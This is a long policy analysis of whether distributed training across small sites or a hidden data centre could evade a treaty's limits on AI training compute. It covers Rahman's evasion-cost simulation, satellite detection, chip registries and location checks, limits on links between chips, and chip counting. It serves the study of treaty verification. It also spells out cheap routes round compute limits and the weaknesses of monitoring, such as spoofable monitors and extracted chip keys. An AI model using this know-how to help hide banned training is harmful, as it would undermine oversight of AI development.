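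Open projects also have to cope with unreliable participants. During the 40-day run that Avraham and colleagues describe, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. In smaller tests, they found that training suffered only when fewer than about 85 per cent of the machines took part in the averaging, and that it recovered once the system removed the failing ones. Lidin and colleagues let anyone with suitable hardware join, so they needed a program to score each contribution and reject poor or copied work. About 24 participants were submitting updates at any time, and the system used updates from about 17 of them. A state or company that owned all its sites could probably do without many of these safeguards.

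Some post-training is much easier to spread across sites. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the more successful kinds of answer more likely. Producing the attempts is inference, and separate machines can do it with a version of the model that is several training steps out of date. To make INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect coordinated more than 800 machines to post-train an existing 32-billion-parameter model. The machines that produced attempts used four times as much computing as those that updated the model.

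### Models trained over the internet

The size of a training run, measured in operations, is roughly six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each parameter, about two operations go to processing a token and four to computing the gradient. The table lists the largest training runs conducted over the internet and two newer ones that split the model among participants.

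| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Approximate FLOP | What each participant held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Full copy |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Full copy |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Full copy |
| Orion-100B (mid-2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | Some of the layers |
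| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Some of the layers |

Training Covenant-72B took about half the computing at which the MIRI draft's outright ban begins and, judging by the reported batch sizes and round times, roughly twelve weeks. The model scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Lidin and colleagues compare it with two models of similar size trained in ordinary data centres, Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 65.6, and LLM360's K2, which scored 65.5. Covenant-72B did somewhat worse than both on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, scoring 80.6 per cent against 84.3 and 82.9. The earlier models trained over the internet were much weaker on MMLU. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7, and the available version of Consilience scored 24.2, no better than guessing.

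Llama 2 70B took about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP, so Covenant-72B did about as well with 57 per cent of the computing. This doesn't mean that scattered training is more efficient, because the models learned from different data with different recipes, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge, and data and recipes were less developed when Llama 2 came out in 2023. The comparison does show that long intervals and heavy compression need not ruin a model of this size. It also shows how far internet training trailed the leading laboratories, since its best result in 2026 was comparable to a three-year-old model.

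Nobody appears to have completed a larger run than Covenant-72B by late 2026. Orion-100B has more parameters, but its developers only set out to test their system and stopped after two days to save money. At its average speed of 9,000 tokens a second, it would have needed almost four years to process as much data as Covenant-72B. The company 0G promotes DiLoCoX, a method it says can handle 107 billion parameters, but presents it as a training framework, not a finished model.

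Pluralis-8B is smaller than Covenant-72B but would be harder for inspectors to deal with, because most of the 330 machines that trained it used consumer graphics cards and were connected over the internet. The run processed 63 per cent as much data per theoretically available chip operation as a comparison system of H100s in one place. Avraham and colleagues report that the model learned almost as well as one trained centrally. No participant ever held all of the model's parameters.

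### Large data centres on dedicated links

People also use "decentralised training" for a quite different arrangement, in which one company connects a few very large data centres with its own optical fibre. If the links are fast enough, the company can keep the standard method and exchange full gradients at every step. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters on about 3,000 chips split between two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, and reached over 96 per cent of the speed of the same number of chips at one site. According to Lockwood's *multicluster training*, Google has trained its Gemini models across several sites.

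Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical network of 23 data centres in the eastern United States. They would sit beside existing gas power plants, draw 10 gigawatts in total and communicate over 4,800 kilometres of fibre. In 100 days they could perform 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the largest training run at the time of the study.

Each training step in this design would take just under five seconds of computing, so the sites would have to exchange their gradients within a quarter of a second to keep the delay below 5 per cent. Light would cross the network in only 24 milliseconds, but the volume of data is harder to handle. The model would have 72 trillion parameters, and the links would have to carry 6 million gigabits a second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable. Even so, the network would cost about $410 million,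 less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres. An ordinary business connection of 10 gigabits a second would be far too slow, since in one second it could transmit the gradients of a model with only about 560 million parameters.

Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single sites while they can get enough electricity, because several sites mean more permits, more engineering and more points of failure. This kind of network would get around local power shortages but do little to hide the training, because each of the 23 sites would draw at least 300 megawatts.

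In an intermediate case, Google DeepMind (2026) used Decoupled DiLoCo to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. These links are far slower than those in the 23-site design, and existing internet connections between data centres can provide them. A developer with several medium-sized data centres might therefore not need to lay any fibre.

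### How large could internet projects become?

Epoch AI is more optimistic about the methods for pooling chips over the internet than about the supply of chips for such projects. It estimates that stronger compression would allow runs with 64 times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 on the same connections, and that overlapping communication with training would multiply that by another four. Together, these changes would allow runs of about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI cautions that developers have not tested many of the techniques at scale or in combination, so some will fail.

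The computing used in the largest internet runs grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or about twentyfold a year, while frontier runs were growing about fivefold a year. The internet runs were still around 1,000 times smaller. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts that this will happen this decade, because projects would have to attract an extraordinary number of chips. At its peak, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A network with about $30 billion invested in hardware, as much as Bitcoin's, might reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

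Growth may already have slowed. Covenant-72B used eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 and came about fifteen months later, a growth rate of roughly fivefold a year. At twentyfold a year, the increase over that period would have been about 42-fold. Two runs are too few to establish a new trend, but they are not evidence that internet projects are closing the gap.

Epoch AI's main doubt is whether open projects can recruit enough participants to match the biggest companies. A state that had already hidden chips at many sites would not have to recruit anyone. Its target would also be much lower than the frontier, since about twice the computing used to train Covenant-72B would reach the level at which the MIRI draft bans training.

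## Would training at many small sites defeat the limits on chips?

Secretly training one model across several small sites would already violate the MIRI draft, which counts chips that work together as one cluster. Article V also forbids parties from splitting an existing cluster to avoid registration. But inspectors would have difficulty finding the sites and proving what they do. Sets of chips below the 16-chip limit are allowed outside declared facilities, so an inspector who finds one has found nothing illegal. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that the owner of such a set could deny doing anything prohibited.

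Scher and colleagues had considered training at many small sites, but they assumed partly that slow internet connections would limit it, and Covenant-72B has since undermined that assumption. Their draft doesn't require owners to register every loose chip. Parties need only make "reasonable efforts" to notice sales that could create new clusters, because Scher and colleagues expected few powerful chips to be missing once the parties had catalogued the clusters.

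### What inspectors would lose

*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by Kryś, Sharma and Egan, distinguishes two ways of training across many sites. In distributed training, one organisation coordinates all the sites. In decentralised training, many people contribute chips and nobody is in charge, although no project had fully reached that state when the paper was written in 2025. A treaty body can order a coordinating organisation to stop, but it would have nobody to give that order to if the network had no coordinator.

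Kryś, Sharma and Egan warn that training across multiple sites could help a developer with "compute structuring", dividing a training run into pieces that each stay below a reporting limit, much as a money launderer divides a large deposit into small ones. The developer might rent chips from several cloud companies, none of which would see the whole run. The companies could detect this by sharing information about their customers, but the three researchers found that work on such checks was moving too slowly.

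Distributed training also makes chips harder to detect. Satellites and electricity records can reveal a large data centre, but a site with sixteen chips has no comparable footprint. Distributed training could let more groups train capable models too, which Kryś, Sharma and Egan think would matter most if the companies that now publish their models' weights stopped doing so.

They also worry that authorities could lose the ability to shut a system down. Anyone can download a published model, but running it on a large scale takes specialised chips, which are mostly in data centres that a government can close. A network of equal participants has no central point to close, and if one machine fails, the others can reorganise and carry on.

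Low-communication methods change where the chips can be, but as Kryś, Sharma and Egan stress, they do not reduce the number needed. For now, a treaty has to control AI chips, which a few companies make, and can leave most other computers alone. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps growing, large training runs could cease to be physically detectable within a decade. It also describes Mueller's more radical argument that AI computing is "just distributed computing", so governing it would require total control of the world's networked computers. That argument would become much stronger if ordinary consumer hardware were enough. Pluralis-8B, trained mostly on consumer graphics cards, used about a fortieth of the computing at which the MIRI draft's ban begins.

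### What it would cost to pass the limits

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulates a well-funded developer that tries to get around such limits. Rahman works at MIRI and uses its draft as the strictest proposal available. Every site in the simulation stays within the 16-chip limit and has an ordinary internet connection, and the developer can train for about two years. The simulation looks for the cheapest hardware that would reach a given amount of training compute, after two kinds of loss:

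equivalent compute = operations performed × η

quality-adjusted compute = equivalent compute × χ

Both factors lie between 0 and 1. The first, η, accounts for the losses from training at separate sites, where copies of the model diverge between exchanges and compression makes their updates less accurate. The second, χ, is a penalty for training a model of the wrong size. Each site has limited memory, so a project with many sites may have to train a model that is too small for its total computing power. Beyond a certain point, training a small model on more data achieves less than training a larger model with the same computing power.

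| Target (equivalent compute) | Rule that uses this number | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted compute | Share of operations left after both losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban in the MIRI draft | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 | 78% |
| 10^25 FLOP | Safety evaluations under the EU's AI Act | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 | 23% |
| 10^26 FLOP | Transparency rules in California's SB 53 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 | 8% |

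The $3.8 billion project spends more than 120 times as much on hardware as the $31 million one, but the resulting model is only as good as one trained at a single site with about three times the computing.

Rahman's cheapest project, at $1.6 million, is the lesser concern. It consists of two undeclared clusters, and just one of these could reach 10^24 FLOP in two years anyway. The ban also includes a margin of safety. The $31 million project is more serious because its model would be about as good as one trained conventionally with twice the computing used for DeepSeek-V3, and many companies and nearly all states could afford the hardware.

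### How far to trust the figures

Nobody has carried out the larger projects in the table. Rahman estimated the losses from experiments with models of up to 16 billion parameters and no more than 16 copies, then extrapolated to up to 250 times as many copies. At the top of the range, the answer depends heavily on guesses. With a more cautious value for one of the losses, quality-adjusted compute at 2,000 sites falls by 49 per cent.

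The Covenant-72B training run partly tests Rahman's simulation. Its participants compressed their updates far more than the 16-fold Rahman had originally assumed, so Rahman revised the simulation in the evader's favour. But the run fell short of even the lowest target in the table, and its sites were too large to go undeclared under the draft. Each had eight B200s, equal to about 18 H100s by the chip speeds Rahman lists.

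Rahman describes the extrapolations as mostly pessimistic about distributed training, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb for the loss from adding sites supports this. For the few dozen sites in the $31 million project, Rahman assumes that a developer needs 2.7 times as much computing as it would at a single site. Epoch AI's rule implies a factor of about two.

The supply of data is a bigger problem for the largest project. Rahman assumes that the evader never runs out of good training text and says the larger cases would need tens of trillions of tokens. But in the simulation, the $3.8 billion project trains a 180-billion-parameter model with about 2.5 × 10^26 operations before losses. At six operations per parameter per token, that requires about 235 trillion tokens, about sixteen times the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek-V3. The developer could reuse data, but the model would learn less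 from each repetition. The $1.6 million project needs only about 3 trillion tokens, so a shortage of data would not stop anyone from exceeding the MIRI draft's limit.

Rahman's two-year time limit comes from a formula by researchers at Epoch AI for the longest training run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three terms are the yearly growth rates of hardware efficiency, software efficiency and spending. When these rates are high, a developer does better to wait and start a shorter run later with better chips, better methods or more money. At recent growth rates, the longest worthwhile run is about four and a half months. After consulting Scher and colleagues, Rahman assumed that a treaty would slow growth to 6 per cent a year for hardware, 50 per cent for software and 3 per cent for spending, which raises the limit to 740 days. So the more a treaty slows progress, the longer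 an illegal run remains worthwhile.

A long run also gives other countries more time to discover it. To finish in six months, the evader would need roughly four times as much hardware, or more if the extra sites lowered efficiency. For the smallest project, that would cost at least about $6 million, which is not much of a deterrent.

These doubts matter far more for the top of the table than for the bottom. A determined developer could very probably use distributed training to exceed 10^24 FLOP. The simulation doesn't support Rahman's further conclusion that distributed training could produce models "as capable as current frontier models". Even the $3.8 billion project reaches quality-adjusted compute equal to only a third of what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5, a model from 2025.

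### Would anyone notice?

Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who study the governance of computing power, think fears about scattered training are overstated. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they argue that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a frontier model, even across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases. Cloud companies already record how much computing power their customers use, and could share that information to catch anyone who split a training run across several providers. A secret builder would also have to lay a lot of optical fibre between its sites.

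This is still a good argument about frontier training, but it applies less well to a treaty that bans training at 10^24 FLOP, because the purchases would be much smaller and the sites could manage with ordinary connections. Transformer itself adds that reinforcement learning might weaken the argument because it needs fewer exchanges between chips.

MIRI makes a different argument about visibility, which is that people have to buy, install and repair the machines at each site, and any of them might talk. MIRI's post refers to "tens of thousands" of sites. In Rahman's paper, published a month later, the largest project needs fewer than 5,000 sites, the $31 million project needs a few dozen, and the smallest needs two.

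An invented example shows how much the number of sites matters. Suppose that each site has a 1 per cent chance of exposure each year, independent of the others, and that training lasts two years. The chance that at least one site comes to light would be:

| Number of sites | Chance of at least one exposure |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4% |
| 30 | 45% |
| 150 | 95% |

A project with thousands of sites would almost certainly be exposed if the risk at each site were independent, but a state could choose loyal staff for all its sites and have its police leave them alone. One exposure might not end the project either, because the newest methods let training continue when some sites drop out. Rahman therefore advises inspectors to visit all the suspected sites at the same time instead of one by one.

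Rahman also rates six countermeasures:

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Limit on memory | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
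| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has tested these measures against a real evader. No measure scores "high" against a state. Whistleblower programmes score poorly against states because one government cannot easily reach or protect people working on another government's secret project.

Rahman advises against both internet measures. Capping connection speeds would make scattered training much more expensive, but it would also slow everyone else's internet, and there are too many customers to audit. Monitoring reveals little because most traffic is encrypted and a small site doesn't send an unusual amount of data. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, lists traffic monitoring as a possible response but notes that competent adversaries might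 defeat it.

### A limit on memory

The original definition of a covered cluster counts only how fast the chips calculate. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a site using them can have more than three times as much memory as sixteen H100s without exceeding the limit. The extra memory lets the site hold a larger model, which reduces the size penalty in Rahman's simulation.

MIRI therefore amended the definition in April 2026. A set of chips now also counts as a covered cluster if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the total in sixteen H100s. Rahman calculates that the change would cut the largest model an undeclared site could hold from about 240 billion parameters to 91 billion. An evader would need about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and reaching 10^25 FLOP would cost roughly 50 per cent more. MIRI's post says the amendment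 "nearly doubles" the cost, but Rahman's paper is later and more detailed.

The post also says that the amendment "closes the distributed training loophole", which is too strong. In Rahman's simulation, the cheapest hardware for 10^24 and for 10^26 FLOP already fits within the memory limit, so the amendment would not affect those projects. It would raise the cost of the $31 million project, which yields a model well beyond what the ban allows and, without the amendment, needs too few sites to be conspicuous. For that project, the extra sites probably matter more than the extra money, because they make exposure more likely. In the invented example above, going from 30 sites to 150 raises the chance of exposure from 45 to 95 per cent.

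Few legitimate owners would notice the change. Research workstations and standard eight-chip H100 servers have far less memory than the limit, and machines for rendering films generally use another kind of memory. But newer AI chips have more memory, and eight B200s would exceed the limit.

Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough. If it isn't, a treaty could lower the 16-chip limit, but that would require more intrusive inspections. Barnett considers advances in distributed training difficult to reverse. The MIRI draft restricts further such research, but developers have already published the methods behind Covenant-72B.

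### Registries and location checks

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advise inspectors to focus on tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many sites act as one. A registry that follows chips from the factory works however the owner arranges them. It is especially useful against scattered training, which wastes computing power and so requires more chips. Rahman estimates that at 10^25 FLOP, the hardware for scattered training costs about three times as much as the hardware for training at one site. An evader could still use chips that never entered the registry.

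A registry records where chips should be, and inspectors can check this by visiting. In future, the chips might help to verify their own locations remotely. A server at a known place would send a chip a random message, which the chip would sign with a secret key and send back. No signal travels faster than light, so the round-trip time limits how far away the chip can be. Ten milliseconds, for example, would prove that the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

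That would be enough to show that a chip had not left a large country, but not which chips were working together. Scher and Thiergart consider this imprecision an advantage, because owners need not reveal exactly where their data centres are. Rahman thinks location checks on a high enough share of chips would rule out distributed training. That seems optimistic, since small sets of chips would be legal wherever they were. The checks would probably be more useful as a warning when many chips stopped responding.

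The main technical weakness of these location checks is their reliance on a secret key. According to Scher and Thiergart, anyone who extracted the key from a chip could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. Old chips are another weakness. Rahman says that many chips already in use cannot be given such checks, and that newer training methods can combine these chips with tracked ones in a single run. Scher and colleagues are more hopeful. They think owners could retrofit existing chips within one or two years, provided that the authorities were already tracking them, but this condition excludes the chips an evader would most like to use.

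The United States is considering location checks for a narrower purpose, which is to enforce export controls against chip smuggling. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, describes them as a leading proposal for doing so. The Chip Security Act, which Congress was considering for its annual defence bill in November 2026, would require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia belongs to the association, but Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, recalled that the company's representatives had reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they put nothing in writing. His account appears in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry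 Group's Doubts* (2026).

Even if Foster is right, the law would do only part of what a treaty needs. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) examines a version in which signals from the chips are just one of several permitted mechanisms and the government would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The requirement would also apply only to chips in foreign countries, but China would want to know about chips in the United States too.

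### Limits on links between chips

Inspectors could also restrict the connections in data centres they already know about. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a group of 128 chips with fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. That connection would be enough to answer users' questions but not to train a model with other groups.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype of this on two machines with two chips each. Standard training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes a second between the machines, and answering text questions sent about 10 kilobytes. They proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second, which was enough for the image and video generation models they tested. Loading a model onto the machines exceeded the limit, so a real system would need an exception for loading.

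When Sarbakysh and Moskvin trained a model with DiLoCo, each exchange of updates produced a burst of 150 to 200 megabytes a second, which was easy to distinguish from normal use. But the limit of 1 megabyte a second would slow DiLoCo far less than standard training. The 10 terabytes that standard training sent would take nearly four months to transfer, while DiLoCo's 100 gigabytes would take 28 hours. The researchers tested only a basic version of DiLoCo, and they accept that further advances might allow training below the limit.

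They also call their prototype "trivially spoofable", because the monitoring software runs on machines that the data centre's owner controls. A treaty would need hardware that the owner could not alter. They did not test reinforcement learning or methods that adjust only a small fraction of a model's parameters, both of which need less traffic between machines. A limit on outside connections also would not stop training that fits inside one group of chips.

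Despite these weaknesses, limits on links could keep declared data centres from lending their chips to a secret network, leaving the evader with only the chips it had hidden. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that even data centres with about 5,000 chips might be able to combine for a large run, and that relatively small ones might therefore need monitoring too. But inspectors can slow a connection only where they know there are chips, so this measure depends on finding the hidden sites first.

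## Could a state hide a large computing site?

A state that kept its hidden chips in one building would avoid the losses that come with scattered training. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed would perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in six months, roughly what Epoch AI estimates for GPT-5. The site would cost about $550 million, including the building, at the $38 billion per gigawatt that Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes for its database of AI data centres. The hardware for Rahman's network of thousands of small sites would cost about seven times as much and yield a weaker model.

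A state that builds a hidden data centre risks other countries finding it. It could instead run banned training in a declared data centre and report the work as something else. Inspectors need quite different tools for finding undeclared sites than for checking declared ones.

### What a large site needs

Electricity is the hardest thing to do without. An Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, or 1.28 kilowatts per chip. Epoch AI adds 14 per cent for other computing equipment to get IT power, then multiplies by 1.2 to 1.4 to include cooling, lighting and losses in power supplies. By this method, 10,000 H100s need about 15 megawatts of IT power and 17 to 20 megawatts in all, and 100,000 need ten times as much.

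Other chips need more or less power for the same computing. In late 2026 Epoch AI listed Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis with some of the newest American chips, at 946 megawatts and 1.11 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) gives 170 megawatts and 81,000 H100-equivalents for a site in Inner Mongolia with Huawei chips. Scaling these figures gives the following comparison:

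| Chips | IT power for 10,000 H100-equivalents | IT power for 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15 MW | 145 MW |
| Mix at Colossus 2 | 9 MW | 85 MW |
| Huawei chips at Horinger | 21 MW | 210 MW |

A state with only Huawei's chips would need about two and a half times as much electricity to do the same computing as one with the newest American chips.

With cooling included, 100,000 H100s would draw up to a quarter as much power as the city of San Diego, which averages about 800 megawatts according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). A site with 10,000 H100s would be far less conspicuous. Scher and colleagues thought inspectors could probably locate sites of that size easily, but analysts who work from public information concentrate on sites several times larger.

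Nearly all the electricity a large site uses turns into heat, so the site also needs a lot of cooling equipment. Most modern AI data centres have this equipment outside the building or on the roof, where satellites can photograph it. Epoch AI distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory by its combination of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation.

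Construction would also provide evidence. A site as large as OpenAI's Stargate Abilene in Texas takes a few thousand construction workers and around two years to build, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Those workers, and the firms supplying generators and cooling units, would know that somebody was building a large data centre, even if they didn't know what it was for. A site for 10,000 chips would need fewer workers and suppliers, and a state could limit the work to people it trusted.

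### What analysts can find from public information

Epoch AI's database is the largest public attempt to locate AI data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) reported 13 sites, all in the United States, with about 15 per cent of the AI computing capacity that chipmakers had delivered worldwide. By September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and 44 per cent of global capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 3 December Epoch AI put the share at 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

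The other half isn't necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI leaves out most sites that opened before 2024 and usually those below about 100 megawatts, although it accepts smaller sites outside the United States. The figure also doesn't mean that analysts would find half of all secret sites, since they learn of most data centres from company announcements, news reports and other databases. In Mississippi, for example, a newspaper report led them to Amazon's data centres in Madison County, where they recognised the buildings by comparing them with an Amazon site in Indiana. They have also found some sites by accident. While searching for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft, but none of these companies was trying to hide its sites.

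Huawei's campus at Horinger is a more useful test because China publishes less about its data centres. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimated the campus's capacity mainly from satellite images. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. One zone has so few cooling towers that its buildings probably do not contain powerful AI chips. In the other two, Cottier and Bye identified four apparently complete AI buildings and concluded that three were already running. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Another showed coloured "ghosts" around the fans, a sign that they were turning, because a satellite camera records different colours at slightly different moments.

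It was harder to work out how many chips the buildings held. Cottier and Bye combined the buildings' estimated power and opening dates with estimates of Huawei's chip sales. They estimated about 113,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Images alone would have left an even wider range, because they don't show which chips are inside. Another site in Inner Mongolia is probably larger. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts it at 123,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI can say only that the chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance.

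Horinger also shows how much warning construction can give. According to Epoch AI, workers began clearing the land in October 2023 and the first AI building was running by June 2025. For those 20 months the project was visible from space but had not yet trained anything. However, the analysts had a lot of public information that a secret project would not provide. An official ceremony marked the start of work, Huawei published documents about its servers, and a local government announced the completion of one building.

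The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* confirms that images work well for tracking construction at a known site. In April 2025, the company building a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that its steel structures were complete, but an image from that month shows unfinished foundations. At the original Colossus site in Memphis, aerial photographs revealed 35 gas turbines, although the permits covered only 15. Its operator later removed the extra turbines.

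According to the same study, satellite images are poorly suited to finding a data centre whose location is unknown. Even very large buildings can look too ordinary to identify, and smaller data centres may occupy existing offices or factories. The study is also more pessimistic than Cottier and Bye about showing that a site is in use, because it treats parked vehicles as the main visible sign. The water vapour and turning fans at Horinger suggest that sharp images can reveal more, at least where the cooling equipment is outdoors. But Epoch AI reports that Amazon's standard data centres can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious external cooling fans. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space, though a violator could still use it for older chips.

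| Method | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary satellite images | Construction, outdoor cooling, generators, substations | Chips and other indoor equipment; sites in existing buildings; anything under cloud |
| Thermal images | Heat from halls, cooling equipment and substations | Sources of heat other than computing may look similar; researchers have done little work on this use |
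| Permits and company statements | Planned power, ownership, sometimes the number of chips | Projects that publish nothing; later changes of plan |
| Estimates from cooling equipment | Approximate power, usually within a factor of 1.4 | The type and use of the chips; sites with indoor cooling |

Government agencies can intercept communications, recruit informants and compare images of a site with electricity records. Treaty inspectors could also ask to enter a suspicious building. If the state refused, the other parties could treat the refusal as a sign of guilt. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares this to practice in nuclear non-proliferation. Such scrutiny would probably reveal a site with 100,000 H100s before it opened, but public evidence does not justify the same confidence about a site with 10,000.

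### Counting chips from the factory

Inspectors can detect a hidden project without finding its building if they can show that chips are missing:

missing chips = chips produced − chips at declared sites − chips certified as destroyed

New production is the easier part to account for. Inspectors could put cameras in the factories, count components at several stages, and check that defective parts are destroyed. They could also count the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. According to Epoch AI, the supply of this memory is the main limit on Huawei's output, but Chinese production is growing, and by 2028 the speed of Huawei's chips will start to matter more. Memory may therefore become less useful as a single point of control.

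Weak production controls have already failed on a very large scale. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) describes how TSMC, without basic checks on its customer, made about three million chip components for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. They gave China computing power equal to about a million H100s, far more than the tens of thousands of chips that RAND cites as typical smuggling estimates. No treaty inspectors were monitoring TSMC's factories, and the chips didn't vanish. Huawei used such components in the two types of chip that Cottier and Bye expect to find at Horinger. But counting the finished chips at Huawei's declared sites would not by itself have revealed the diversion, because inspectors need production records to know how many chips to expect.

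Existing chips are harder to count because inspectors have to reconstruct who bought them. Concentrated ownership makes this easier. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The remaining chips belong to many other companies, governments and universities, some of which may have resold chips.

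### How many chips might escape?

Nobody has tried to count the world's chips, so any figure for how many a count would miss is conjecture. A member of MIRI's governance team offered a personal guess that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would go unmonitored, for example because their owners hid them before the treaty began.

In the AI Futures Project's Plan A, 98.5 per cent of existing chips are located. That figure looks more precise, but it comes from a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments cooperate closely. Even if the two governments found every chip owned by the five big American companies, they would have to find about 95 per cent of the rest to reach 98.5 per cent overall.

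The remaining 1.5 per cent would still be about 225,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate of a world stock of roughly 15 million in late 2025. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Another year at that rate would bring the stock to about 50 million, of which 1.5 per cent is 750,000.

At 40 per cent utilisation, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic. If all the missing chips were in one place and worked on one model, they could do the following:

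| Missing H100-equivalents | Source of the figure | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | FLOP in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Low end of the MIRI guess | 2.9 days | 6 × 10^25 |
| 225,000 | 1.5% of the late-2025 stock | 3.1 hours | 1.4 × 10^27 |
| 500,000 | High end of the MIRI guess | 1.4 hours | 3.1 × 10^27 |
| 750,000 | 1.5% of the projected late-2026 stock | 56 minutes | 4.7 × 10^27 |

In 8-bit arithmetic, which Epoch AI believes most frontier training now uses, 10,000 chips might need only a day and a half.

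The table supports Scher and colleagues' view that the number of missing chips matters more than the percentage. Finding 99.9 per cent of 50 million chips would be extremely difficult, and the remaining 50,000 could still reach the MIRI draft's ban threshold in 14 hours. To leave fewer than 10,000, inspectors would have to find more than 99.98 per cent. The required percentage also rises as the stock grows, which is a reason to begin counting early. The percentage is more meaningful under Plan A, because a hidden project would be competing with declared ones.

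The table also exaggerates the danger, because missing chips would not all belong to one owner. Some would be in a university storage room or a bankrupt company's warehouse. A state that controlled 500,000 H100s could not easily run them in one place, since they would need about 725 megawatts of IT power, nearly as much as Stargate Abilene was using in late 2026. It would have to divide them among several dozen inconspicuous sites and use training methods that need little communication between sites. Satellite surveillance therefore limits how many chips a violator can gather in one place, and chip counting limits how many it has in total, although ten thousand chips at a single medium-sized site might evade both checks.

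### Would the hidden chips wear out?

A hidden stock of chips shrinks over time if production monitoring keeps its owner from getting replacements, because chips fail with use. Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how many would survive five or ten years of heavy use. As an illustration, if a tenth failed each year, a stock of 10,000 would shrink to about 5,900 after five years and 3,500 after ten.

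Chip failure makes a hidden project weaker over time only if the treaty also slows research much more than Rahman assumed, because better training methods can make up for the lost chips. If methods improved by 50 per cent a year, as Rahman assumed, the site's effective compute would grow by 35 per cent a year even with a tenth of its chips failing annually, since 0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35. After ten years, with about a third of its chips left, the site could do twenty times as much useful training in a year as at the start. A third of the surviving chips would have to fail each year to cancel out that rate of improvement.

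### Checking what declared chips compute

Even if inspectors know where a data centre is and how many chips it contains, they still have to establish that none of its work is banned training. The owner will not want to give them full access, because that could let a rival copy valuable models or read customers' data. Much of the technical work on verification tries to let inspectors check for banned training without exposing this information.

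The basic method is compute accounting, which works much like a financial audit:

1. The operator keeps a register of every job, including the code and data used, the chips involved and the time taken.
2. Inspectors test a sample of the entries to see whether the jobs happened as described.
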